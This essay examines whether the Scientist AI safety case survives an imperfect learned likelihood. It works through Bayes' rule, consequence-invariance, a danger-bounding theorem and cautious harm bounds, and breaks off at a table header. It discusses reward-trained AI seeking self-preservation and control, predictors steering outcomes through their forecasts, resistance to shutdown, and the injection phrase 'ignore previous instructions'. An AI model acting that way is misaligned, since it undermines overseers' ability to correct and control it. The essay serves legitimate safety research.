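# Does the safety case for a non-agentic Scientist AI survive an imperfect learned likelihood?

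## The argument, and where a language model enters it

Scientist AI is a proposed AI system that only estimates how probable statements are. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) presents it as an alternative to AI agents, which plan and act towards goals. The lead author, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, launched a nonprofit called LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to pursue the idea. According to *How to keep AI in check?*, a November 2026 article by Be Giant, LawZero started with $40 million from philanthropic backers.

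The proposal responds to a worry about training. Developers train today's systems partly by rewarding results and partly by having them imitate human writing. Bengio's group argues that rewarding results can produce a system that seeks results nobody asked for, and that imitation can carry over human motives such as self-preservation. On this view, a system that only applies the rules of probability to a fixed body of evidence would avoid both problems. But those rules require a quantity called the likelihood, which nobody can calculate exactly for most theories written in ordinary language. A language model, a neural network trained to predict text, can estimate it but will make mistakes. It is an open question how much those mistakes weaken the safety case.

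### Bayes' rule on three theories

Suppose doctors give a new drug to two patients and both develop a rash. A theory is a possible explanation of how such data arise, and it must give every possible observation a probability. In the first of three competing theories, the drug does nothing to the skin, and 10% of patients get a rash anyway. In the second, it causes rashes in some people and raises the rate to 50%. In the third, it causes rashes in most people, and the rate is 80%.

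The prior is the probability each theory has before the data come in; take 70%, 20% and 10%. The likelihood is the probability a theory gives to the data actually observed, which for the 80% theory is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. Bayes' rule multiplies the two for each theory and divides by the total, so that the results add up to one:

P(theory | data) = P(data | theory) × P(theory) ÷ (the sum of that product over all theories)

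The result is the posterior, the probability of each theory in the light of the data.

| Theory | Prior | Likelihood of two rashes | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No effect: 10% get a rash | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.007 | 5.8% |
| Rash in some: 50% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.050 | 41.3% |
| Rash in most: 80% | 0.10 | 0.64 | 0.064 | 52.9% |

After two patients, the last theory has gone from least probable to most probable. A Bayesian forecast for the next patient still averages all three theories' forecasts, weighted by the posterior, which gives 63.6%. Much of the safety argument depends on this averaging. When two theories fit the data equally well and only one predicts harm, a system that used only the other would be confidently wrong if the harm occurred.

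If every likelihood is wrong by the same factor, the posterior does not change, because the factor cancels in the division. Only the part of an error that differs between theories, called the differential error, changes their relative probabilities. It is usually measured in nats, the unit of natural-log probability; one nat is a factor of about 2.72. If only the 80% theory's likelihood is one nat too low, at 0.235 instead of 0.64, its posterior falls from 52.9% to 29.2%, the 50% theory becomes the most probable at 62.1%, and the forecast for the next patient drops to 55.3%.

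### The design of 2025 and its restatement

The original Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories about causes, written as statements in natural or formal language, in proportion to their posterior probability. An inference machine, a neural network, takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability of that answer, averaged over the theories as in the drug example. Bengio and colleagues separate the two because a theory of the world may be short even where its consequences are laborious to work out. The rules of the board game Go, for example, fit on one page, but strong play takes a large neural network. The world model can also generate as much synthetic training data for the inference machine as the computing budget allows.

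The Scientist AI's prior favours short theories. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, so ten extra bits reduce it by a factor of 1,024. This is also an argument against theories that contain a hidden agenda, because instructions for an agent take up bits too. The inference machine keeps no memory between questions and always gives the same answer to the same question.

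*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal version of the argument, which LawZero announced on 2 July in a press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The paper calls the question-answering network the Predictor. Another component, the Explainer, proposes intermediate statements relevant to a question, much like the steps of a proof sketch, and the Predictor assigns each a probability. Ordinary program code around the two, called the Scaffold, controls what the system releases. The posterior still ranges over causal theories, but these no longer come from a separate world model. As *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explains for a lay audience, they are implicit in the network, and the Explainer makes parts of them explicit.

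The restatement also specifies the training data more closely. Direct measurements, the output of executed code and proven theorems enter as facts. Nearly everything else enters as a record of who said what and when, and the truth of each statement is a hidden variable that the Predictor estimates. Fornasiere and colleagues imagine an internet flooded with pages saying that the Earth is flat. An ordinary language model trained on those pages would tend to repeat the claim. A Predictor trained on the labelled version would learn something about the people who write such pages, and need not change its estimate of the Earth's shape.

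### Three claims that can fail separately

It is easy to hear "safe" and think of one property. The case for Scientist AI contains three.

Honesty means that the system's answers report a posterior and serve no other purpose. Bengio and colleagues (2026) define honest answers as calibrated, fair and non-strategic, and explicitly allow an honest system to be mistaken because of a bad prior, too little data or too little computation. With a faulty likelihood, a system can be entirely non-strategic and still be badly calibrated, meaning that events it rates at 10% happen far more or less often than one time in ten.

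Non-agency means that nothing in the system pursues outcomes. The 2025 proposal treats agency as a matter of degree in three respects: intelligence, the means to act on the world, and goal-directedness, which is a preference for one outcome over another. The design keeps the intelligence, limits the means of action to reporting probabilities, and aims to remove the preferences through consequence-invariant training, in which no signal depends on what happens in the world once the Predictor's answers are in use. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a classifier that only fits its data has no goal, but one whose designer gives double weight to one category has a preference. By that standard, a likelihood biased towards one kind of theory is close to a preference, even if nobody intended the bias.

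Safety in use is the claim that a guardrail built on the Predictor prevents harm. The guardrail blocks an action or an answer when it estimates that the probability of harm is too high. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy example in which a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor puts the chance at 55%. Before the system releases this number, the guardrail estimates the probability that doing so would cause a harm on the designers' list, and compares it with the probability of the same harm if the system gives no answer. The estimate for release is 30%, which is far too high for a poison, so the user receives only the symbol "noprediction".

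None of the three claims guarantees the others. A Predictor that answered 50% to every question would be a useless guardrail, but it would pass the 2026 paper's formal test of indifference to consequences, as the paper acknowledges for constant predictors in general. Conversely, a good guardrail could be built on a system that has goals, as long as it caught the dangerous actions. The paper's central theorem bounds the chance that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but it leaves out harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes and measures danger against the posterior rather than the real world. Other work tries to address part of what the theorem omits by putting a cautious upper bound on the probability of harm.

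### Where the likelihood comes from

The drug theories included numbers, but most theories stated in words do not. For example, we cannot calculate the probability of two rashes in two patients from "The drug irritates skin that is already inflamed" without specifying how many patients had inflamed skin, what else they were taking and how carefully the doctors looked. A full calculation would sum over every combination of the circumstances the theory does not specify, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of circumstances.

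Some researchers avoid this by making the theories executable. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) models human reasoning using theories that each pair a sentence with a short Python program, and the likelihood comes from running the program. *Language and Experience* (Colas, Mills and colleagues, 2025) does much the same for simple video games. Its system replays a player's moves 20 times under a candidate set of rules and counts how often each observed event occurs. The resulting frequency is still a coarse estimate, since 20 runs only allow steps of 5%, but its errors come from the small number of runs rather than from interpreting a sentence.

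The method doesn't work for theories that nobody can turn into a program, or for data that no program produces. Colas and colleagues meet this limit in the same study, because their players also receive written advice from earlier players. To judge how well a set of rules explains a piece of advice, they describe the rules to a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, and use the probability it assigns to that exact message. "Avoid yellow at all cost" should be more probable if the rules say that yellow objects kill. Colas and colleagues concede that the language model is not an accurate model of human speakers, but reply that only relative likelihoods matter. This is mathematically correct, and it means that errors common to all theories don't affect the posterior. Errors that differ between theories still can.

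*Verbalized Particle Posterior* (Zhang, Lian and Li, 2026) uses a language model in another way. The model reads a theory stated in words and applies it to predict a label for each example. Each correct label contributes a factor of 0.95 to the theory's likelihood, and each wrong one a factor of 0.05. One wrong label therefore lowers a theory's likelihood by a factor of 19, just under three nats, relative to a theory that predicted the label correctly. The scoring does not distinguish a false theory from a true one that the language model applied badly. The method still works well on small tasks with checkable answers. In one task, the hidden rule was that a number gets the label 1 when the sum of its digits is even. Theories weighted by this likelihood reached 100% accuracy in every run, while an unweighted vote among five separately trained theories averaged 67.2%.

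Scientist AI's designers do not want to rest the final system on an off-the-shelf language model. The 2025 proposal adapts existing language models as guardrails only in the short term and plans to train the long-term system from scratch. The 2026 paper likewise says that the Predictor does not start from a pre-trained language model, but that experiments that do start from one are valuable. Training from scratch removes the tendency to imitate people, but it does not supply exact likelihoods. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in 2025 that, in practice, the inference machine may itself have to estimate the likelihood of the data under each theory.

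They even predict the direction of one error. Theories whose consequences take a lot of computation to work out will get likelihoods that are too low, so for a large molecule the system would favour a rough chemical theory over the quantum physics beneath it. They present this as reasonable, and for chemistry it is. But it also means that the plan included a systematically biased learned likelihood (one estimated by a trained model) from the beginning. The version researchers can build and measure today is a language model that reads theories written in words.

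### An error in the target and an error in reaching it

To turn likelihoods into a posterior, Bayes' rule multiplies each theory's likelihood by its prior to get a score, then divides by the total score of all theories, but there are too many theories to list. Colas and colleagues count more than 10²⁰ possible rule sets for a game with only five objects. The main tool the 2025 proposal names for this problem is the generative flow network, a neural network that writes out a theory piece by piece, choosing each piece at random with learned probabilities. The network produces a given theory with probability q, and training also adjusts a number Z that estimates the unknown total. When each theory can be written in only one order, a standard training rule reduces (log Z + log q − log score)² over many sampled theories. If this reaches zero for every theory, q equals the score divided by Z, and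 since probabilities add up to one, Z must be the total. In the drug example, the network would then produce the three theories 5.8%, 41.3% and 52.9% of the time, without anyone adding up their scores. Training may still miss a good theory that the network never generates, and Bengio and colleagues note that researchers had so far tried such methods only on short theories in narrow fields.

The training rule's only access to the truth is through the score. If the likelihoods are wrong, enough training will produce perfect samples from the wrong posterior. Four objects therefore need separate names. In the table, the 80% theory is correct and the learned likelihood has the one-nat error from before. The predictor (the trained network whose answers approximate a posterior) is only partly trained, so its answer of 60% is an assumed figure.

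| Object | What it is | Chance of a rash in the next patient | What narrows the gap to the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| True process | Whatever actually produces the data | 80% | |
| Ideal posterior | Bayes' rule with exact likelihoods | 63.6% | More data, if one of the theories is right |
| Learned-likelihood posterior | Bayes' rule with learned likelihoods | 55.3% | A better likelihood |
| Predictor | The trained network's answer | 60% | More computation |

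The two posteriors differ by 8.3 percentage points. This is target error, because the network is being trained toward the wrong posterior. The predictor differs from the learned-likelihood posterior by 4.7 points. This is approximation error, and further training reduces only this error. Here the two errors have opposite signs, so training the network perfectly would move its answer from 60% to 55.3%, further from both the ideal posterior and the truth.

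This qualifies one of the proposal's main claimed advantages. Bengio and colleagues argue that, unlike present systems, Scientist AI becomes both more accurate and safer with more computing power, because its training objective has a single best solution and the network converges on it. The network converges towards whatever posterior the score defines. If the inference machine supplies its own likelihoods, extra computation may improve those as well, but the convergence argument takes the score as given, so it does not cover a score that depends on the machine being trained. If a fixed language model supplies the likelihoods, training the predictor for longer does not change them.

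The 2026 paper has symbols for the true process, the ideal posterior and the Predictor, but not for the fourth object, the learned-likelihood posterior. This is because the paper requires a training objective that is minimized only at the ideal posterior. A system with a learned likelihood does not meet that requirement unless the errors happen to cancel.

Suppose a guardrail stops the drug trial whenever the predicted chance of a rash exceeds 60%. With the ideal posterior, it stops the trial. With the fully trained predictor, which puts the chance at 55.3%, it lets the next patient take the drug, even though that patient's chance of a rash is 80%. The predictor's answer is still honest in the sense that it is non-strategic and has no goal behind it.

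## The case that prediction errors do not create a dangerous system

LawZero considers a failure like the one in the drug trial an accident. The nonprofit worries more about a predictor that underestimates harm whenever doing so helps bring about some outcome. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, argues that an AI needs both the capability and the intention to cause serious harm, except by mistake. He expects capabilities to keep growing, so his research tries to remove the intention. Bengio told the podcast host Rob Wiblin in April 2026 that the mathematics does not protect against people who misuse the AI. He presents it only as a guarantee that the AI will do nothing bad "of its own accord".

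### An honest system can be wrong

In the same interview, for the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Bengio reduced the problem of building safe AI to training it to be honest. The 2026 definition of honesty has three terms (calibrated, fair and non-strategic), and the last matters most here. Bengio and colleagues require that the prior, the set of available theories and the data determine every answer, and that no preference about what happens after the answer is given influences it.

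The paper lists several causes of honest mistakes, such as a poor prior or too little computation, but does not include errors in the likelihood. In its formalism, a theory is a causal model written as a program, so the theory itself fixes the probability of each observation. LawZero's reasoning still extends fairly easily to learned likelihoods. If a language model misjudges how well a theory explains some data, and nobody chose or trained the model for the effects of that misjudgement, the answer will be worse but still will not serve an aim.

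A guardrail does the most damage when it is confidently wrong, so Bengio and colleagues focus on questions where the predictor is much more confident than the ideal posterior. With a tolerance of 10%, these include every case where the predictor's probability of harm is below 5% and the posterior's is above 10%. They prove that such cases become vanishingly rare among the questions people actually ask as training continues. The proof relies on their assumption that the predictor converges to the posterior on almost all questions, since the two probabilities differ by more than five percentage points in every such case. If the likelihood is learned, the result holds only relative to the posterior based on that learned likelihood.

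In his 2025 talk, Bengio concludes from the same idea that the system may fail to report things it could have worked out, but that we can trust it when it is confident. He therefore does not claim to solve eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a trained model to reveal what it represents internally.

### Where a motive would come from

According to LawZero, today's AI systems acquire motives by imitating human writing and by being rewarded for results. In a September 2026 blog post, *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, Bengio adds that a system trained by reward keeps acting after training as if the rewards were still coming. Such a system may come to pursue staying in operation and gaining control, because both help with almost any goal.

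Even when a predictor is rewarded only for accuracy, its forecasts can influence the events that decide its score. LawZero gives the example of a footballer in Brazil's World Cup team who predicts that Brazil will lose and then throws the game.

Suppose the depositors of a shaky bank read a published forecast. If it gives a 20% chance of a bank run, most of them stay calm and the chance really is 20%. If it gives 97%, they panic and the chance really is 97%. Both forecasts are accurate. A standard scoring rule penalises a forecaster by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. The average penalty is 0.50 nats for the 20% forecast but only 0.13 for the 97% forecast, because the outcome is then almost certain. Training on scores collected after publication would therefore favour the predictor that causes bank runs, even though nobody wanted or rewarded a bank run.

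Consequence-invariant training removes this incentive by forbidding training from rewarding, penalising, ranking or selecting a predictor because of the consequences of using its answers, whether those consequences are real, predicted or desired. Bengio and colleagues apply this ban to the quantity that training minimises, the rule for updating the network and the rule for choosing among saved versions of it. For example, choosing the saved version whose forecasts proved most accurate after release would break the ban. The ban covers predicted consequences because a system can anticipate feedback it has not yet received. In Bengio's 2025 example, a predictor trained to reduce its own future errors would have an incentive to bias its answers so that engineers gave it more computing power.

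The predictor still has to forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, because the guardrail depends on these forecasts. The solution is to treat the released answer as imposed from outside. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the training questions as hypothetical: if the system were to output q, how probable would this event be? The predictor is trained on this question for many values of q, and the training never evaluates which value would turn out best. In the bank example, ordinary code would then choose between 20% and 97% by explicit criteria that people can audit, and it could choose the safer one. Fornasiere and colleagues concede that how to get accurate answers to these hypothetical questions is an open problem.

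Bengio and colleagues also sketch one way to obey the ban. They would split training into two parts, one that fits explanations to the recorded data and one that extends those explanations to forecasts, and would prevent errors in the forecasts from changing the explanations. Events that follow a release can still become data, but only as ordinary records in a later training run.

### Futures that the prior cannot tell apart

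The ban governs how developers train the system. Bengio and colleagues also want to define what having no preference looks like in the system's answers. They start from the idea, which Fornasiere and colleagues use to define goals, that a system with a goal favours one outcome over another when everything else is equal. The formal definition makes "everything else is equal" precise.

Suppose a fair coin toss tomorrow will decide whether a new clinic goes to the north town or the south town. Now swap heads and tails in every possible future, along with everything that follows from the toss. The past stays the same, and the prior gives each future the same probability as its swapped version. The paper writes such a reshuffling as σ. Formally, σ is an invertible map from possible worlds to possible worlds that leaves everything in the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every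 event. If y is the statement that the north town gets the clinic, σy is the statement that the south town gets it. A predictor Q is consequence-invariant if, for every such reshuffling and every question it can answer about y given x,

Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx)

A coherent predictor must then give each town 50%. One that said 60% for the north would have a lean that no evidence supports.

Few swaps qualify as reshufflings. Exchanging "harm" and "no harm" qualifies only if the prior treats the two as equally probable in every detail, including all their causes and effects. Where the past already settles a question, no reshuffling changes the answer, so the definition imposes no constraint.

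The ideal posterior always passes the test, and the proof takes two steps. Write P₀ for the prior. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(σy | σx, data) = P₀(σy and σx and data) ÷ P₀(σx and data)

The data lie in the past, so σ does not change them. Each event on the right is therefore the reshuffled version of an event without σ, and the prior gives both the same probability. So we can erase every σ, which leaves P(y | x, data).

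This proof helps LawZero's case more than the paper points out. The formalism treats theories, like the data, as past variables. A learned likelihood is computed only from a theory and recorded data, so permuting possible futures cannot change it. The posterior therefore keeps the symmetry even if learned likelihoods, however inaccurate, replace the exact ones. Errors in weighing theories cannot create a preference between futures that the prior treats as equal. This holds only if each theory's forecasts remain exact. If a language model also works out what the theories predict, its forecasts may favour the north town because of something in its training text, which can break the symmetry.

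However, the test provides little information about the errors that matter in the drug trial. Two patients have already developed a rash, so the past distinguishes the outcomes there. The one-nat error lowers the forecast for the next patient without breaking any symmetry.

The paper applies its requirement to training. The predictor itself does not have to pass at every stage, and a randomly initialised network almost certainly will not, because its errors are lopsided. Training must treat a predictor and its reshuffled counterpart alike, giving both the same loss and the same probability of each update. Bengio and colleagues call this a strong requirement that is difficult to check from the system's answers. They believe it should be possible to design an objective that has the property by definition, but they have not yet worked out exactly how the formal property relates to the informal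 ban.

### A random walk that follows its own forecast

The paper's main example shows the kind of steering that the symmetry can prevent. A whole number z goes up or down by one at each step. The chance that it goes up equals the predictor's published forecast of that chance, limited to between 25% and 75%. Any forecast in that range is accurate, so accuracy does not determine which one to give. A predictor with a hidden aim could therefore choose forecasts that steer z toward that aim.

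Suppose the aim is to hold z at +10. The predictor would forecast a 75% chance that z goes up whenever z is below +10, and a 25% chance whenever z is above it. Either way, z would move towards the target by half a unit per step on average.

Another reshuffling swaps up and down by reflecting z about zero. Consequence-invariance then requires the forecast of an upward step at z to equal the forecast of a downward step at −z. The steering predictor gives 75% to going up at +5, so to be consequence-invariant it would have to give 75% to going down at −5, which moves z away from the target of +10. A consequence-invariant predictor therefore cannot steer towards +10 from both sides of zero.

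Bengio and colleagues state two limits. The first is that zero is its own mirror image, so a predictor can push z towards zero from both sides and still pass. The same applies to any outcome that the mirror leaves unchanged. For example, a predictor could push z outwards on both sides, making it likely to end up more than 100 away from zero.

The second limit is that the strength of the protection depends on how many reshufflings turn the target into a different outcome that the predictor's bounded set of questions can express. The paper does not analyse this. In a variant of the example, z moves around a ring of positions and chance shifts the starting point after deployment. Every position then has equally probable alternatives, so the predictor cannot steer towards any particular one.

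Many real harms are less symmetric than positions on a ring. One of the paper's examples is an AI system that reduces people's ability to inspect, retrain or shut it down. That event has no obvious mirror image that is equally probable. Without one, symmetry offers no protection, so the broader safety argument has to come from the theorem.

### The theorem and its two factors

Training starts from a random network and moves towards a posterior. Fornasiere and colleagues argue that neither a random network nor an ideal posterior is agentic, because neither has coherent goals. But training might produce a dangerous predictor partway through, and someone might deploy it. The theorem limits the chance of a dangerous predictor at every step of training.

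The case starts by defining danger in terms of a harmful event that the designers choose. The guardrail withholds any answer whose release would raise the log-odds of that event, ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) for probability p, by at least a set amount compared with giving no answer. A predictor counts as dangerous if all its guarded answers together raise the log-odds by more than a second threshold, A_safe, compared with a system that never answers. For example, if the chance of harm is 1% when the system never answers and A_safe is 0.7, a predictor is dangerous if it raises the chance above about 2%. The ideal posterior supplies these probabilities.

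Next, the paper sorts predictors by loss, the quantity that training minimises, which is zero only at the ideal posterior. It divides the range of losses into narrow bands of equal width. Predictors in the same band are about equally far from the posterior overall, but their errors may fall on quite different questions. Two quantities describe the bands:

- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training, when the networks are random.
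- **C_bad** is the most that training can multiply the dangerous share within a band, taking the worst band and the worst step.

The theorem states that, at every step of training,

chance that the predictor is dangerous ≤ C_bad × R_shell

To prove the bound, take any step and any band. The chance that the predictor is both in that band and dangerous is the chance that it is in the band times the dangerous share of the band. That share is at most C_bad times its value before training, which is at most R_shell. The chances of being in each band add up to one, so summing over all the bands gives a total chance of being dangerous of at most C_bad × R_shell.

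With invented numbers, the calculation looks like this:

| Loss band | Chance of being in the band | Dangerous share before training | Multiplied by | Dangerous share now | Contribution to total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1 in a billion | 100 | 100 in a billion | 90 in a billion |
| Middle | 9% | 4 in a billion | 20 | 80 in a billion | 7.2 in a billion |
| High | 1% | 2 in a billion | 1 | 2 in a billion | 0.02 in a billion |

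The total chance of a dangerous predictor is about 97 in a billion. The theorem's limit is higher, at 400 in a billion, because it multiplies the largest starting share (4 in a billion) by the largest multiplier (100), even though they come from different bands.

The paper proves only this arithmetic. It assumes that C_bad is finite, and that training never produces a kind of predictor that had no chance of occurring at the start. It argues, without proof, that both factors are small. If C_bad in the example were 250 million, the limit would be 100% and the theorem would be useless. A multiplier that large is not absurd. Hardly any random network can complete an English sentence, yet training routinely produces networks that can, because the objective rewards them.

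Consequence-invariance is the main reason to expect a small C_bad, although the proof does not use it. If no training signal refers to consequences, training can favour dangerous predictors only through an accidental link between danger and something that does affect the updates, such as the size of the gradients. Bengio and colleagues propose testing whether such quantities predict a proxy for danger among predictors with similar losses. If they do, C_bad may be large. For R_shell, the argument is that serious harm requires many mistakes that fit together, which random errors rarely do.

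Nobody can calculate either factor directly in practice. Finding many dangerous predictors in one band would disprove a claim that R_shell is small, but failing to find them would not confirm it. The low-loss bands are especially hard to sample because a randomly initialized network almost never falls in one. LawZero's press release fairly describes the result as "a formal case resting on assumptions, not an absolute guarantee".

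A considerable strength of the theorem is that it classifies predictors by their answers. The bound therefore holds whether a dangerous pattern comes from ordinary error or from a hidden optimiser (a part of the network that has come to pursue its own goal), and it does not require researchers to read the network's internal representations.

If training aims at the learned-likelihood posterior, the bands are centred on that posterior, and the lowest band contains predictors close to it. The arithmetic still works. But if that posterior is dangerous behind the guardrail, most predictors in a narrow enough band around it may be dangerous too. R_shell would then be close to one, and the theorem would give no protection.

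LawZero's best reply is that a posterior becomes dangerous in this sense only if its errors line up with a particular harm. Bengio and colleagues reply similarly about systematic misreadings of language. They accept that a misreading aligned with the harmful event would be dangerous, but expect such misreadings to be rare in each band and expect training not to favour them. That is reasonable for errors that arise by chance in a random network, but less convincing for errors that a fixed language model builds into the target, since every training run inherits the same ones.

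### The limit of unlimited computation

Bengio and colleagues offer a simpler result for readers who doubt that C_bad is small. As computation grows without limit, the predictor approaches the ideal posterior, so the guarded predictor approaches a guarded ideal posterior. If that guarded posterior keeps the added risk below A_safe, the trained system does too in the limit. This argument uses neither C_bad nor R_shell, but it does not rule out a dangerous predictor partway through training.

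The case rests on two premises: that the predictor converges, and that the guardrail is adequate when it uses the ideal posterior. Checking answers one at a time does not establish the second premise. If the guardrail releases any answer that adds less than 0.01 to the log-odds of harm, and these effects add up, a thousand releases could add almost 10. That is enough to raise the chance of harm from 0.1% to nearly 96%. Bengio and colleagues therefore treat adequacy as a separate condition that someone must check or assume for each deployment. They suggest dividing a fixed total of acceptable risk among the releases.

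With a learned likelihood, the guardrail has to be adequate when the learned-likelihood posterior runs it, and in the drug trial it is not.

### What the argument assumes and excludes

The formal framework requires at least one correct theory among those the system can consider. Bengio and colleagues argue that this holds because theories may use natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, which is enough to express every known scientific model. The system could plausibly write down a correct theory. But a learned likelihood can give that theory a score that does not match what the theory implies, so the requirement can be met even if no theory, as scored, fits the world.

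The prior must also be neutral, which in the paper means broad and favouring short descriptions. Nobody can have designed it, or selected the data, to steer the posterior towards a harmful result. One worry is that a theory involving a hidden malicious agent might dominate the posterior. Bengio and colleagues reply that this would make the guardrail stricter, because a posterior that gives such a theory high probability also predicts the harm the agent would do. Their reply depends on the posterior weighing the theory correctly. If a learned likelihood scores theories about malicious agents too low, the guardrail loses this added strictness.

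The theorem does not cover attacks made through the questions. The paper gives reasons to expect some resistance to these attacks. An instruction such as "ignore previous instructions" enters the system as a record that somebody wrote those words, and the predictor has not been trained to obey it. An attacker might still corrupt the training data or the software that labels it. The theorem also does not cover deliberate misuse, agents built on top of the predictor, or interactions between predictors.

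Two further exclusions matter more for learned likelihoods. First, the theorem does not establish that the ideal posterior assigns enough probability to the relevant hazards. If the data contain too little about a toxin, the posterior may put its danger near zero, and a predictor that helps someone make it would count as safe. Second, the paper excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes caused by a lack of data or computation. The claim that errors do not create a dangerous system is therefore partly a matter of definition, because the theorem counts a predictor as dangerous only if it adds too much risk by the ideal posterior's estimate. The argument that dangerous predictors are rare covers only harms that need many mistakes or very large ones. It does not cover one low estimate of risk that lets a patient take a harmful drug, even if the patient is badly hurt.

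## The case that safety needs conservative bounds on harm

A perfect Bayesian calculation can also underestimate a risk. Before the doctors in the drug trial have treated anyone, the three theories still have their prior probabilities of 70%, 20% and 10%, and the average forecast of a rash is 25%. A guardrail that stops the trial when the forecast exceeds 60% would therefore let the first patient take the drug, even if the 80% theory is true. GS AI seminars' *Bayesian oracles and safety bounds*, the announcement of a talk by Bengio on guaranteed safe AI, asks what can go wrong with a perfect posterior if the true theory is "a minority voice" on harm.

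In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) propose that the guardrail should use the highest probability of harm that any still-plausible theory gives, rather than the average. The paper appeared at the Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence in 2025. Its short proofs show exactly where the likelihood has to be right.

### A committee with one correct member

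The paper starts with a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well. One member has the correct theory, but nobody knows who. Averaging their forecasts gives each member an equal vote. Suppose nine of ten members put the chance of harm from some action at 1%, and the tenth, who is right, puts it at 90%. The average is 9.9%, so a guardrail with a 10% limit allows the action. The highest forecast, here 90%, can never be lower than the correct member's.

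In practice, some theories are more plausible than others, and a theory that the data have nearly ruled out should not be able to block every action. The difficulty is deciding how improbable a theory must become before the guardrail can safely ignore it.

In the formal version, harm is an event that either happens or does not. Each theory gives it a probability in a context, such as an agent's situation and the action it proposes. The guardrail checks actions as they come up, because nobody can test every situation in advance. Developers do not have to write a precise safety rule, but they need a process that generates data about harm, and the paper leaves that process to future work.

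This approach concerns only safety in use. The predictor can still report its averages unaltered while the guardrail bases its decisions on the maximum. The standard is also stricter than the 2026 theorem's, because it bounds the probability of harm under the true theory, regardless of the probability the ideal posterior assigns.

### Independent data

The easier case assumes that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution, like patients who arrive at random from the same population. A 1949 theorem by Joseph Doob then implies that the posterior of the true theory tends to 100%. This requires that the true theory has a prior above zero, the theories are countable (they can be listed, even if the list is endless), and no two theories make identical predictions.

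From some point on, then, the true theory is the most probable one. The guardrail uses the "cautious" theory, which has the largest product of posterior and probability of harm. Writing P for a theory's posterior and h for the probability of harm it gives,

P(true) × h(cautious) ≥ P(cautious) × h(cautious) ≥ P(true) × h(true)

The left inequality holds because the true theory has the highest posterior, and the right one holds because the cautious theory has the largest product. Dividing by P(true) gives h(cautious) ≥ h(true).

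The weakness is that the guarantee holds only "from some point on". Before the drug trial has any data, the products are 0.07, 0.10 and 0.08, so the guardrail uses the theory that puts the risk at 50%, which underestimates the true risk of 80%. After two rashes, the products are 0.006, 0.207 and 0.423, and the guardrail uses the correct theory.

The paper gives the average rate at which the true theory gains on a rival, but no general number of observations that is enough. This rate is the relative entropy between them, the average log ratio of the probabilities they give to data from the true theory. The 80% theory gains an average of 0.19 nats per patient on the 50% theory. It starts 0.69 nats behind because its prior is half as large, so at that rate it needs about four patients to catch up. A rival with more similar predictions would take longer to overtake.

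### Data that depend on earlier events

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so its data are not independent. It may never try an action that would distinguish two theories, in which case the true theory might not become the most probable. Bengio and colleagues still prove that the true theory's probability is unlikely to ever become very low.

The proof follows the inverse posterior, 1 ÷ P(true), which is large when the true theory looks bad. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule gives

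new inverse = old inverse × (average probability of z over all theories) ÷ (probability of z under the true theory)

Observing z multiplies the inverse of the true theory's posterior by a ratio. The numerator is the average probability of z across theories, weighted by the current posterior, and the divisor is the probability the true theory gives z. To find the expected new inverse, we multiply each possible value by the chance of the z that produces it and add the results. Because the true theory generates the data, that chance equals the divisor, and the two cancel. This leaves the old inverse times the sum of the average probabilities. That sum is at most one, so the inverse posterior does not rise in expectation.

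In the drug trial, the true 80% theory has a prior of 10%, so the inverse of its prior is 10. If a patient gets a rash, the theory's posterior rises to 32% and the inverse falls to 3.125. If the patient doesn't, the posterior falls to 2.7% and the inverse rises to 37.5. The expected inverse is 0.8 × 3.125 + 0.2 × 37.5, which is again 10.

The cancellation is the step that needs exact likelihoods, because the actual probability of z must equal the probability that the calculation uses for z under the true theory. With a learned likelihood, the two can differ.

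The next step is Ville's inequality, from 1939. If a quantity is never negative and does not rise in expectation, its chance of ever reaching k times its starting value is at most 1 in k. Bengio and colleagues explain this with a share whose price does not rise in expectation. If the share had more than a 5% chance of reaching 20 times its price, buying it and selling at that point would make an expected profit, which contradicts the assumption about its price.

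The inverse posterior starts at 1 ÷ prior. For any small number δ, setting k to 1 ÷ δ gives the central result:

With probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior of the true theory never falls below δ times its prior.

With δ at 5%, the 80% theory has at least a 95% chance of staying above 0.5% forever. The paper shows that no better general floor exists. In its example, the first observation is certain under a false theory but has probability δ under the true one, and the two theories make the same predictions afterwards. If that observation occurs, the true theory's probability drops to about δ times its prior (when the prior is small) and stays there.

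### The cautious set

Dividing the largest product of posterior and probability of harm by the floor gives a crude bound. After two rashes, this bound is 0.423 ÷ 0.005, or about 85, which is useless because no probability exceeds one.

A better bound uses the cautious set. With theories ranked from most to least probable, a theory belongs to the set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every theory above it. The guardrail then uses the highest probability of harm given by any theory in the set. A lower α makes the set larger, and at α = 1 only the top theory remains. For any α above zero the set is finite, even if there are infinitely many theories.

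Now choose α below δ times the prior of the true theory. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's posterior always stays above α. The combined posterior of any group of theories is at most one, so the true theory always qualifies. The highest probability in a set that contains the true theory cannot be lower than the true theory's own. So with probability at least 1 − δ, at every time and for every proposed action,

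true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm in the cautious set

Suppose the 80% theory is true but the first patient does not get a rash. The posteriors are then 84%, 13.3% and 2.7%, and the average forecast is 17%.

| Cut-off α | Theories in the cautious set | Highest chance of a rash | Guaranteed chance that the set always contains the true theory |
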